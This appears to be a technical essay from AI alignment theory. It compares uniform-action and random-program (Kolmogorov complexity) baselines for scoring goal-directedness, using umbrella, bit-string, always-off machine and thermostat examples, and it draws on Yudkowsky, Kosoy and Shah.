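# Scoring goal-directedness against random programs or random actions

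## What is scored, and two ways to draw a random policy

A measure of goal-directedness assigns a number to how strongly a system's behaviour serves some goal. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want such a measure because it might let them tell from behaviour alone whether a program, an animal or a person pursues a goal, and which one. One way to build the measure is to calculate how rarely a randomly drawn behaviour would serve a candidate goal at least as well as the observed behaviour does. If about one draw in a thousand would, the observed behaviour scores about ten bits, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024.

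One way to produce random behaviour is to flip a fair coin for each action. Another is to generate a random computer program and let it choose the actions. For the same system and goal, the two methods can give scores that differ by thousands of bits.

### Policies, utility functions and expected utility

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations and actions. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section 9.3, *Sequential Decisions*) gives the example of a person who sees a weather forecast and decides whether to bring an umbrella. If the forecast can only be rain or dry, there are four policies: always bring it, never bring it, bring it only on a rain forecast, and bring it only on a dry forecast.

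A utility function is a rule that gives a number to each course of events. Here it plays the part of a candidate goal, something the person might be after. Let U give 10 for staying dry with free hands, 7 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, and 0 for getting soaked. Let half of all forecasts be for rain, and let rain follow 80 per cent of the rain forecasts and 20 per cent of the dry ones. (These figures are stipulations for illustration.)

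The expected utility of a policy is the average of U over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Carrying the umbrella only when rain is forecast yields 7 on half the days. On the other half, it yields 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the policy's expected utility is 7.5. The expected utility is 7 for always carrying the umbrella, 5 for never carrying it, and 4.5 for carrying it only when dry weather is forecast.

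The score of a policy π on a utility function U is

g(π|U) = −log₂ Pr[a baseline policy does at least as well as π on U]

where the baseline is the probability distribution from which the random comparison policies come. Suppose the four umbrella policies are equally probable. Only one of them reaches 7.5, so following the forecast scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. Always carrying scores 1 bit, never carrying about 0.4, and the perverse policy 0, because every policy does at least as well. The score depends only on rank. Following the forecast beats always carrying by a mere half point of utility, and still earns a whole extra bit.

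### Drawing a policy action by action

The umbrella calculation used the uniform action baseline, which draws each action at each decision point independently and with equal probabilities. This description can be misread as a single random policy, such as flipping a coin every morning to decide about the umbrella. That policy has a single expected utility (6, with the numbers above). If it made up the whole baseline, the probability that a baseline policy does at least as well would be 1 for any policy worth 6 or less and 0 for any policy worth more, so every score would be zero or infinite.

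Drawing all the random actions beforehand solves this problem. A table lists every possible history, one per row, and each row is assigned an action drawn uniformly at random, which then stays fixed. Each finished table is a deterministic policy with its own expected utility, so a distribution over tables gives a distribution of expected utilities with a measurable tail. With n rows and A possible actions, there are Aⁿ tables, each with probability A⁻ⁿ. A single run of a randomly filled table looks the same as a run of a policy that draws each action at random as it goes, but only the tables give graded scores.

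The number of rows grows quickly with the number of days. Suppose the umbrella example lasts ten days, with independent weather, utility added up over the days, and a policy that can also use all earlier forecasts. There are 2 possible forecast histories on the first day, 4 on the second, and 1,024 on the tenth, which makes 2,046 decision points. (The table also has rows for histories that contradict the policy's own past actions, but they are never used.) At each decision point, following the day's forecast is strictly better. A random table therefore does as well as the simple rule "carry the umbrella when the forecast is for rain" only if all 2,046 fair draws come out right, so the rule scores 2,046 bits. This follows directly from the definition, though it is an odd result for such a short rule.

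### Drawing a policy by writing a program

The other baseline uses description length. The description length of an object x, written K(x) and also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in some fixed universal programming language. A string of a million ones has a short description because a loop and a number are enough to produce it, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. By convention, no complete program is the beginning of another, so a machine that reads bits one at a time can detect when a program has ended. This convention also guarantees that the values 2^(−length), summed over all programs, total at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

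Now let a coin supply the bits of the program. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), and the probability of getting x as output is the sum of these terms over every program that produces x:

m(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x

This is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who invented it for predicting sequences. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* introduces it as a way to assign a probability to any finite string over a finite alphabet.

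The coding theorem, a standard result of algorithmic information theory, ties the two notions together:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x

The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. Infinitely many longer programs also output x, but together they raise m(x) by at most a constant factor. To prove this, suppose we run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have output x so far. Each time the total passes another power of one half, we reserve a codeword of roughly matching length for x. There is room for all the codewords because the probabilities of all outputs sum to at most 1. A fixed decoding program can replay this process to recover x from its codeword, so x has a description of about −log₂ m(x) bits.

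The theorem applies to finite objects, and a policy over a fixed number of steps is a finite table. A program baseline can therefore be defined by drawing random programs until one specifies a policy for the setting at hand. This produces a policy π with probability of about 2^(−K(π)), and the discarded draws shift every score by the same constant. The procedure can't be carried out in full because there is no general method for determining which programs will ever finish. K is uncomputable for the same reason, but the length of any program that specifies π is an upper bound on K(π).

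Suppose, again for illustration, that the shortest program for the ten-day umbrella rule takes 30 bits. The program baseline then draws the rule about once in a billion tries, so the score is at most about 30 bits, compared with 2,046 before. A cap of this kind holds for every policy. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so the probability in the definition of g is at least the probability of drawing π. Hence g(π|U) is at most K(π), up to a constant, for any U. Under the uniform action baseline, the corresponding cap is n·log₂A, which grows with the number of decision points and does not depend on how simple the policy is.

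Switching programming languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant is negligible for objects with very long descriptions, but for a ten-bit string the translator can be longer than everything else in the calculation.

### Charging for the goal

A policy can easily score high on some utility function if one may choose the function afterwards. For example, the perverse umbrella policy scores 0 bits on U but 2 bits on −U. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a sharper version of this problem, in which thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence and perhaps a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that describing a mind's goals and power is useful only if it shortens the total description of what one observes.

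The net score puts this into a formula by subtracting the description length of the goal:

net score = g(π|U) − K(U)

A short derivation, which is this report's own, explains why K(U) is a sensible amount to subtract from the score. For any utility function U and number b, the policies that score at least b are exactly those that do at least as well as the worst policy among them. By the definition of the score, their total probability is therefore at most 2^(−b). A net score of at least b requires a score of at least b + K(U), which a random draw reaches with probability at most 2^(−b−K(U)). The terms 2^(−K(U)) sum to at most 1 over all utility functions that a program can compute, so the probability that a policy drawn from the baseline has a net score of at least b on at least one of them is at most 2^(−b).

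The argument works for every baseline, which limits what a high net score can establish. A net score of 20 bits under the uniform action baseline is excellent evidence that the actions were not fair coin flips. But they could still have come from a simple mechanism with no goal, because such a mechanism also behaves very differently from coin flips. A net score of 20 bits under the program baseline is evidence against simple mechanisms as well.

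The same ingredients give a rule for inferring which goal a system has:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a baseline policy does at least as well as π on U]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side equals 2 to the power of the net score, so the goal with the highest net score is the most probable, and each additional bit doubles a goal's odds.

The rule looks like Bayes' theorem, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of the goal, but its denominator is a tail probability (of doing this well or better), whereas Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the actual result. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this objection to Yudkowsky's measure in 2008 and likened the use of a tail to the fallacy behind p-values. If we knew in advance that any real optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance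 produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter also noted that the measure would be right if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits.

The same condition applies to the goal rule, by another derivation made here. Baseline policies reach g bits or more with probability 2^(−g), so they become half as common with each additional bit. If agents with goal U are spread evenly over all scores up to some ceiling, the evidence for such an agent over the baseline grows as 2^g, which is one divided by the tail probability. Multiplying this by the prior gives the rule, provided the ceiling is the same for every goal. The rule therefore assumes that agents are spread evenly across levels of competence, which is probably not true of people and animals.

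### Where the program baseline comes from

Yudkowsky defines the optimization power behind an outcome as the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in a preference ordering. In a finite space, this share can be found by counting outcomes, but in general it requires a measure on the space. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the proposal with an explicit default distribution, which can represent beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. Yudkowsky also extended the idea to plans. A plan is optimized to the degree that its expected utility is improbably high relative to a measure over all possible plans.

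Yudkowsky's essay does not settle which measure over plans to use, but one of its remarks comes close to the program baseline. Yudkowsky observed that a person who sees an obvious program for computing many solutions will judge all the solutions together to be no harder than writing the program. He treated this as a fact about what impresses people, separate from optimization power itself.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, made program length part of the measure itself in a forum comment of May 2020. In the simpler of its two versions, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g when there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment, ζ, such that every policy π′ with at least π's expected utility satisfies

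K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the system's supposed beliefs differ from it. Without this penalty, one could explain any behaviour by assuming the system believes that everything else leads to disaster. After rearranging, g is the length of the shortest policy that does as well, minus the penalties for the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy's 2020 g is therefore what this report calls a net score.

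Kosoy later explained in a note that, with the utility function and beliefs held fixed, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, applied to policies instead of outcomes, with random policies weighted by 2^(−complexity). The match is not exact, because the 2020 definition considers only the shortest policy that does as well, while a tail probability sums over all such policies. The tail version therefore gives a lower score if a great many longer policies also succeed.

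The tail probability appears in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical universe, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in November 2021. They define an agent's intelligence as minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a "baseline policy mixture" ξ incurs no more loss (negative utility) than the agent's own policy. The mixture ξ is a distribution over deterministic functions from histories to actions. The definition leaves ξ open, so it allows the uniform action baseline, but Kosoy and Appel recommend a simplicity prior, which favours policies with short descriptions. They also note that an agent's intelligence relative to the Solomonoff prior cannot exceed the agent's Kolmogorov complexity.

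The goal-inference rule comes from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), Kosoy's proposal for an AI that would identify the people who brought it into existence, infer their utility functions from what they do, and act on them. Summaries of PreDCA tend to mention only "a random policy", without specifying how it is drawn. Readers have assumed fair draws and found that the rule then favours a utility function that rewards only doing exactly what the system does. Kosoy's own texts suggest the program baseline instead.

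Kosoy has described the goal-inference rule as a best guess after a short time's thought and would want theorems before trusting it, but is fairly optimistic that the definition of g is close to correct. The use of program length alone may also need revision. In the discussion under *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy called the version of a later agency measure that ignores computing time only a toy model.

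### Ten binary steps

A system that observes nothing and outputs a 0 or a 1 at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible policies, one for each string of ten bits. Suppose one such system outputs 1111111111 and another outputs 1101000110. One candidate goal for either system is "the more ones the better". Another is a utility function tailor-made for that system, which gives 1 for its exact sequence and 0 for anything else.

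Scores under the uniform action baseline can be calculated by counting strings, without inventing any numbers. Only one of the 1,024 possible strings has ten ones, so the constant system scores 10 bits on "more ones". The irregular string has five ones, and 638 of the 1,024 strings have five or more, so it scores about 0.7 bits. Each system scores exactly 10 bits on the goal tailor-made for it.

We have to invent the description lengths, because for strings this short the true values depend almost entirely on the programming language. For illustration, we assume 5 bits for the constant sequence, 12 bits for the irregular one (its ten bits plus 2 for "print the following"), 6 bits for "more ones", and 2 bits more than the sequence itself for a tailor-made goal.

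| System and candidate goal | K(U), stipulated | Score, uniform | Net, uniform | Score, program | Net, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111111111, more ones | 6 | 10 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 1111111111, tailor-made | 7 | 10 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 1101000110, more ones | 6 | 0.7 | −5.3 | at most 5 | at most −1 |
| 1101000110, tailor-made | 14 | 10 | −4 | 12 | −2 |

(The "at most" entries are there because the constant sequence, with probability 2^(−5), also has at least five ones.)

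Before K(U) is subtracted for the goal's complexity, the program baseline gives its highest stipulated score, 12 bits, to the irregular sequence. This is expected, because random programs rarely produce any particular irregular string, so a goal that demands that exact string is hard to satisfy by luck. Only subtracting K(U) removes the apparent achievement, since the goal must also contain the string.

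The two baselines give different results for the constant sequence. The hypothesis "it is trying to output ones" scores 4 bits better than fair coin flips but 1 bit worse than random programs, because a program that prints ones is at least as likely to be drawn at random as a description of the goal. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* informally reaches the same conclusion as the random-program baseline about a coin that lands heads every time. We can just say that it always lands heads, without adding that it wants to.

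## A machine that never changes and a random lookup table

Two devices observe nothing and output "on" or "off" at each of 100 steps. One is a machine that always outputs "off". The other reads its outputs from a table that somebody filled in beforehand by flipping a coin 100 times. Neither device seems to have a goal, so a good measure should give both a low net score. Under the uniform action baseline, however, the machine's net score is about 90 bits. It scores this high because of a utility function that anyone can write down for any system.

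### A goal that fits any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used such a utility function in 2018 in an argument about coherence theorems. These theorems show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Shah argued that they don't imply that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals, as some people had concluded, because every policy maximizes some utility function. For any policy, one such function gives 1 for each action the policy would choose given the history so far, and 0 for any other action. The policy scores 1 at every step, and a policy that ever acts differently gets a lower total. One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the argument with a twitching creature and notes that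 other people had made the underlying point before Shah.

The tailor-made utility functions in the ten-step example were slightly stricter than the step-by-step version, because they rewarded only a perfect match. A commenter pointed out to Shah that the step-by-step version can fail if one wrong action makes a longer run of right ones possible, and requiring a perfect match avoids this problem.

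The essay *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and picks the behaviour that maximizes the tailor-made utility function. The second program is longer and predicts no better. The essay proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximizer.

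Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues some goal, which is no reason to fear laptops. I think this objection works against another proposal in the same essay, where the best model depends on the observer's abilities and available time. It is weaker against a comparison of program lengths, which depends only on the programming language. The net score makes a similar comparison in bits, but it matches the essay's verdict on the twitching robot only with some baselines.

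### What the tailor-made goal earns

The net score of a tailor-made goal is derived here. Let π be a table with N entries, each an action from a set A, and suppose every entry has some chance of being used. Let U be the utility function tailor-made for π.

A program for U can contain the program for π, run it, and compare the actions one by one. This adds a fixed number of bits, so K(U) is at most K(π) plus a constant. K(U) can't be much smaller than K(π) either, because a short program can recover π from U by trying every table until one gets the maximum score. The two are therefore equal up to a constant.

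Only π itself does as well as π on U. Under the uniform action baseline, a random table matches all N entries with probability |A|^(−N), so the score is N·log₂|A| and

net score, uniform = N·log₂|A| − K(π), up to a constant

Under the program baseline, the coding theorem gives π a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), so the score is about K(π) and

net score, program = K(π) − K(U) = 0, up to a constant

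The uniform expression is the number of bits saved by writing the shortest program for the table instead of listing its entries. It measures how compressible the behaviour is, without reference to any purpose. Any system that behaves regularly for long enough gets a large positive value.

For illustration, we assume that the always-off policy takes 6 bits to describe and its tailor-made goal takes 10. For the coin-flip table we assume 102 bits, and 106 for its goal. 102 bits is realistic for a typical table because very few random sequences have short descriptions. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of coin-flip sequences can be compressed by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

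| System | K(π), stipulated | K(U), stipulated | Score, uniform | Net, uniform | Score, program | Net, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 6 | 10 | 100 | +90 | 6 | −4 |
| Coin-flip table | 102 | 106 | 100 | −6 | 102 | −4 |

Subtracting K(U) handles the coin-flip table, because the table's tailor-made goal has to contain all 100 flips. It lowers the unchanging machine's score only a little, because a goal tailor-made for simple behaviour is simple too. So under uniform actions, penalizing complex goals does not solve Shah's problem.

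The problem also gets worse with time. If the machine stays off for a million steps, the longer run adds perhaps 20 bits to the description of the policy, and the uniform net score rises to almost a million. The program net score stays at −4, because the descriptions of the policy and the goal grow by the same number of bits.

Under uniform actions, it is hard for a more sensible goal to outscore the tailor-made one. No score can exceed 100 bits, so a rival goal cannot beat the tailor-made goal by as much as 10 bits, and a looser goal scores far lower. About 54 per cent of all tables are off at least half the time, so the machine scores only 0.9 bits on the goal "be off at least half the time". If we assume 12 bits for this goal, its net score is about −11, and the goal-inference rule favours the tailor-made goal by 2^101 to 1.

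The tailor-made goal would probably also win under the program baseline. If roughly half of the policies drawn there are off at least half the time, the looser goal again nets about −11, 7 bits below the tailor-made one. But both net scores are now negative, so neither is evidence that the machine is pursuing anything. The goal rule only ranks the candidates against each other, so it gives an answer even for a system without a goal.

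In 2020 a commenter raised a version of Shah's objection with Kosoy, arguing that a small wrapper around any policy makes it optimal for some reward function, with minimal overhead in complexity. Kosoy replied that this overhead is very large under the 2020 definition. A policy counts as highly intelligent only if it has a goal much less complex than the policy itself, counting computing time in the complexity of both, and a goal tailor-made for the policy is never that much simpler.

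Uniform random draws cause this problem only when the goal can also be chosen freely. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also use uniformly random policies for comparison, but they don't search for the goal that fits best. One version of their measure is a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting the observed policy by drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting the observed policy by drawing a policy uniformly at random.

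Xu and Rivera tested the approach on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which every state has an action that leaves the system where it is. They found optimal policies for random rewards in half of the environments, assigned random policies in the other half, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. Staying put was the most predictive feature, and policies rated as more goal-directed did it less. A policy that stays put everywhere is the one most similar to the machine that is always off, and it would presumably rate low, since few random reward functions make it optimal. However, the result depends on how one draws the reward functions. A uniform draw gives no preference to simple goals, and Xu and Rivera mention a simplicity prior as an alternative.

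### Each baseline as a null hypothesis

As derived earlier, a policy drawn from the baseline has a net score of at least k on some utility function with probability at most 2^(−k), so a random draw would match the machine's 90 bits with probability at most 2^(−90). The bound depends on the values 2^(−K(U)) summing to at most 1, which follows from Kraft's inequality. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes this as a scarcity of short codes. Sixteen outcomes, for example, cannot all have codes shorter than 4 bits. Similarly, at most 1,024 goals can have descriptions of exactly 10 bits, and for each of them, at most a 2^(−k−10) share of the draws has a net score of at least k. Without subtracting K(U), there would be no bound, since each of the 2^100 tables scores 100 bits on a goal tailored to it.

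Each baseline is therefore a null hypothesis about where the behaviour came from, which a high net score would refute. Under the uniform action baseline, the hypothesis is that coin flips chose the actions. The machine's net score of +90 refutes this, since coin flips would produce a score that high with probability at most 2^(−90). Under the program baseline, the hypothesis is that a randomly drawn program, most likely a short one, chose the actions. The machine's net score of −4 gives no reason to doubt this, and the machine does run a short program.

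The coin-flip table could plausibly have come from either baseline. It fits the program baseline even though no short program produces it, because a random program can have the form "print the following", followed by 100 arbitrary bits.

Statisticians who compare models by code length use a similar result, the no-hypercompression inequality. *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (2018) uses it to test whether a clique in a network (a group of nodes that are all linked to one another) could be there by chance. The method encodes the network with a code based on a null model and again with a code that exploits the clique. If the null model is true, the clique code saves k bits or more with probability at most 2^(−k), so the chance of saving ten bits or more is below one in a thousand. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) rejects the null model with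 confidence 1 − 2^(−k) when the saving is k bits.

For a tailor-made goal under uniform actions, the net score is such a saving, apart from the constant. For other goals the two differ, because g is based on a tail probability. Under the null model, the average of 2^(saving) is at most 1, so 2^(saving) can be read as a likelihood ratio. The average of 2^g can exceed 1. If U ranks all 2^100 tables without ties, the table in place i has 2^g = 2^100/i, and the average over all tables is the sum of 1/i, or about 70 by this report's own calculation. So a net score of k bits limits the rate of false alarms to 2^(−k), but it does not in general make a goal 2^k times as likely as the null hypothesis.

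The inequality holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, so for net scores one has to choose the programming language in advance. Suppose someone looks at the coin-flip table and then adopts a language with a 2-bit command that prints it. With the same 4 bits of overhead as before, the tailor-made goal now takes 6 bits, and the uniform net score rises from −6 to +94. Under the program baseline, the new command also makes the table likely to be drawn, so its score falls to 2 bits. The net score stays at −4 because this baseline uses the same language for the policy and the goal.

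### How far apart the two scores can be

For the machine, the uniform score exceeds the program score by 94 bits, and the gap would grow without limit in a longer run. The program score never exceeds the uniform score by much, as another derivation in this report shows.

Among the programs that the program baseline can draw is one that specifies the number N and then copies the random bits that follow into a table with N entries. A random program begins with this code and the right N with probability of about 2^(−K(N)), and the rest of it then fills the table uniformly. (If the number of actions is not a power of two, the code needs a slightly more elaborate way to turn bits into actions.) Any set of policies therefore has at least 2^(−K(N)−c) times as much probability under the program baseline as under the uniform one, where c is a constant. Applying this to the set of policies that do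 at least as well as π on U gives

program score ≤ uniform score + K(N) + c

The same holds for net scores, since K(U) comes off both sides.

K(N) is the number of bits needed to specify the length of the table, and it grows very slowly with N. The Elias delta code, a standard self-delimiting code for whole numbers, takes 11 bits for N = 100 and 28 bits for N = 1,000,000. If the baseline keeps only programs that produce a table of the right size, the K(N) term cancels and only a constant remains. The coin-flip table's program score, for example, is slightly higher than its uniform score, at 102 bits against 100.

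The program baseline is therefore the stricter test. A policy with a program net score of 50 bits has a uniform net score of at least 50 − K(N) − c bits, so evidence against random programs is almost always evidence against coin flips too. The converse is false, since the score of the machine that never changes is evidence against coin flips but not against random programs.

The derivation also works for any other baseline that a program can sample from, with that baseline's description length in place of K(N). One could try to correct the uniform baseline with a biased coin that gives "off" with probability 0.9, which lowers the machine's score from 100 to about 15 bits and its net score from 90 to about 5. This helps only because we knew what regularity to expect. A machine that alternates between "on" and "off" would need a different correction. The program baseline includes all such corrections,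 each with a weight that depends on its description length.

### Can coin flips produce an agent?

A score under the program baseline can exceed the policy's description length, K(π), by at most a constant, so a short program without access to randomness cannot produce a policy with a high score. But most tables of 100 coin flips have a description length of about 100 bits, so this limit does not rule out that a typical random table is strongly goal-directed.

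Kosoy expects that most policies are not goal-directed, and has conjectured a precise version of this. Let ϖ be a program that turns an endless supply of fair coin flips into a policy. Kosoy conjectures that the average goal-directed intelligence of the resulting policies is at most about K(ϖ). Goal-directed intelligence is essentially Kosoy's 2020 measure, calculated for the goal and beliefs that make it largest. If the conjecture is true, coin flips do not on average add intelligence beyond what the length of ϖ allows.

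For finite tables, we can derive a similar statement about net scores from the results above, though the derivation is this report's own. Suppose the baseline is the policies that ϖ produces. By the null-hypothesis bound, a policy from ϖ has a net score of k or more against this baseline with probability at most 2^(−k). Switching to the program baseline raises the net score by at most K(ϖ) + c. So a policy from ϖ has a program net score of K(ϖ) + c + k or more with probability at most 2^(−k), and the average is at most K(ϖ) + c + 1.5. For a table of coin flips, K(ϖ) is about K(N), so the average net score can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the table's length. The argument holds for any fixed beliefs about the environment, and also for freely chosen beliefs if we subtract their description length too.

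This does not prove Kosoy's conjecture, because Kosoy's measure uses only the shortest policy that does as well. Kosoy's measure is therefore at least as large as the net score, up to a constant. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether the two always agree up to a constant.

An invented example shows how the two measures might differ. Suppose the goal is to avoid being predicted by an opponent who can predict every policy with a short program. A random table escapes prediction about half the time, so doing that well is common among random tables and earns a low score against them. No short program does as well, so Kosoy's measure could be high. The example fails if a short program can simulate the opponent, since another short program could then run the simulation and do the opposite. A real difference would have to depend on something that no program can compute, and the Solomonoff prior,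 which Kosoy's definition uses for beliefs, is uncomputable.

The bound limits how often high net scores occur, but leaves open whether they can occur at all. It also applies to more than tables of coin flips. Suppose a short program could simulate the evolution of life from simple physical laws and random bits, and output a finite table of one creature's behaviour. That program is a ϖ with a small K(ϖ), so the creatures it produces would have low program net scores on average, however capable they were. This seems wrong for animals, and I suspect the problem comes from ignoring computing time, since the program is short but would take enormously long to run. An earlier version of Kosoy's conjecture, from 2020, uses a complexity measure that takes computing time into account.

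## A thermostat

Unlike the machine that is always off, a thermostat measures the temperature and responds to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the thermostat a standard borderline case in debates about goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance barely works on a thermostat, which Dennett regards as about the most degenerate case worth considering, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires.

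Attributing a goal to a thermostat helps people predict its behavior if they don't know how it works. Engineers don't need the goal, because the mechanism is just as easy to describe. For this reason, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, place the thermostat on the borderline between agents and devices. Attributing a goal to a lectern is even less useful. We can predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to, but we already knew it would and chose the desire to fit. A tailor-made utility function has the same flaw.

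### One hundred readings

At each of 100 steps, a thermostat receives a reading, "hot" or "cold", and turns the heater on or off. The right action is "on" for cold and "off" for hot, and the utility function U counts the right actions. The heater does not affect the readings, which are as unpredictable as coin flips. The unpredictability matters because if the house were always cold, a thermostat stuck on "on" would score as well as a working one.

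A table with a row for every history of readings would have 2^101 − 2 rows, so a perfect thermostat would score about 2.5 × 10^30 bits by the method used for the umbrella. To get a more useful number, we compare policies only on the sequence of readings that actually occurred, which has 100 decision points.

Under the uniform action baseline, all 100 actions come out right with probability 2^(−100), so a perfect thermostat scores 100 bits. For a thermostat that is right 90 times, we add up the ways to be right at least that often:

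Pr[at least 90 right] = [C(100,90) + C(100,91) + … + C(100,100)] / 2^100 ≈ 1.5 × 10^(−17)

Here C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of 100. The score is about 56 bits, so ten mistakes lower it by 44 bits. A thermostat stuck on "on" is right about 50 times and scores only 0.9 bits, so on this goal the uniform baseline clearly separates a working thermostat from a broken one.

For the program baseline, we have to assume some description lengths. Suppose it takes 5 bits to specify that a program is a rule on the current reading, and 2 more to pick one of the four such rules (always on, always off, on when cold, on when hot). About one random program in 128 is then a perfect thermostat, so no thermostat can score more than about 7 bits on U.

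This limit also applies to the thermostat that makes ten mistakes, even if its program is much longer. Listing ten arbitrary mistakes would take about 44 extra bits, but the 7-bit program does at least as well without them.

Suppose we assign 20 bits to the goal of heating the room when it is cold and not when it is hot. The perfect thermostat then has a net score of +80 under uniform actions and at most −13 under the program baseline.

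The goal-inference rule would rank a simpler goal higher. Dennett notes that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A goal that mentions only the device's input and output signals fits its behaviour equally well. If this goal takes 11 bits (7 for the rule and the same 4 bits of overhead as before), its net scores are +89 and −4. The goal-inference rule gives it odds of 512 to 1 (2^9) over the 20-bit goal under either baseline, but the net scores keep the same signs.

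### Running for longer

A thermostat follows the same rule at step 1,000 as at step 1, so its program stays the same length while the uniform score keeps growing.

| Steps | Right actions | Score, uniform | Net, uniform | Score, program | Net, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | +80 | at most 7 | at most −13 |
| 100 | 90 | 56 | +36 | at most 7 | at most −13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +980 | at most 7 | at most −13 |
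| 1,000 | 900 | 535 | +515 | at most 7 | at most −13 |

The break-even length is the amount of behaviour after which the program's length caps the score. For a policy that only a perfect match can equal, it is

break-even length = K(π) / log₂A

where A is the number of possible actions. For the perfect thermostat it is about 7 steps. In a run of three steps, the two baselines may well agree, because a random policy gets all three right one time in eight and many random programs will too. A thermostat that is right nine times out of ten has a uniform score of 6.5 bits after ten steps, so it reaches its break-even length shortly after that.

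With a 20-bit goal, the perfect thermostat's uniform net score becomes positive after 20 steps and keeps growing with each step. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, since a longer run makes coin flips a worse explanation, but much less reasonable for a measure of how goal-directed something is. A thermostat that takes one reading a minute and never errs scores 525,600 bits in a year. A person who chooses among eight actions every second for four hours cannot score more than 43,200 bits, whatever the goal. Dennett thinks that thermostats and people differ only in degree, but by a very great degree, presumably with people as the more goal-directed.

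Dividing the score by the number of steps would stop the growth. But the perfect thermostat would then get 1 bit per step, and so would any other two-action system that perfectly achieves a goal only one sequence of actions can satisfy, including the always-off machine with its tailor-made goal.

### A controller with tunable gains

Modern thermostats often use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, as Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) mention in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. A PID controller calculates the error, the gap between the set temperature and the measured temperature. It then sets the heater's power to a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. The three weights, called gains, have to suit the room.

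*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that a simple on/off thermostat typically leaves the temperature cycling around the set point, whereas a controller that adds up the error over time can eliminate a constant error.

Suppose, for illustration, that the heater has 16 power levels, the PID formula takes 20 bits and each of the three gains takes 10. The controller's description length is then 50 bits. Each step contributes up to 4 bits to the uniform score, so the break-even length is about 13 steps, and over 100 steps the uniform score could reach 400 bits.

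The program score depends on how well the gains are tuned. If half of all settings keep the room at least as close to the set temperature as the controller's own settings do, the score is at most 21 bits. If only one setting in 4,096 does, the limit rises to 32 bits, and the net score on a 20-bit goal could be as high as +12. A high program score also requires a demanding goal. If U only requires the room to stay within two degrees of the set temperature, an on/off rule may do equally well, in which case the controller's score falls to that rule's few bits.

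So a well-tuned controller can have a positive program net score where the simple thermostat cannot. But the extra bits may not measure goal-directedness. Good gains contain information about how fast the room warms up and loses heat. Ruffini uses this kind of shared information to define a model: a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. Kosoy's 2020 definition penalizes beliefs, so information about the room would not count towards the controller's intelligence. If that information takes 12 bits, the net score falls from +12 to zero. A short program could also find good gains by trying them all on a simulated room, unless we penalize its running time.

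Ruffini uses a third kind of baseline, the same room with the regulator switched off. Ruffini counts a regulator as good if the record of the room's temperature, or of its error, has a shorter description with the regulator on than with it off. An on/off thermostat passes this test. But the test compares the thermostat with only one alternative, so it does not measure how rare the thermostat's success is. Any regular temperature record also scores well, so a device that kept the room at a steady 35 degrees could do as well as one that kept it at 20.

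### Changing the language or the list of actions

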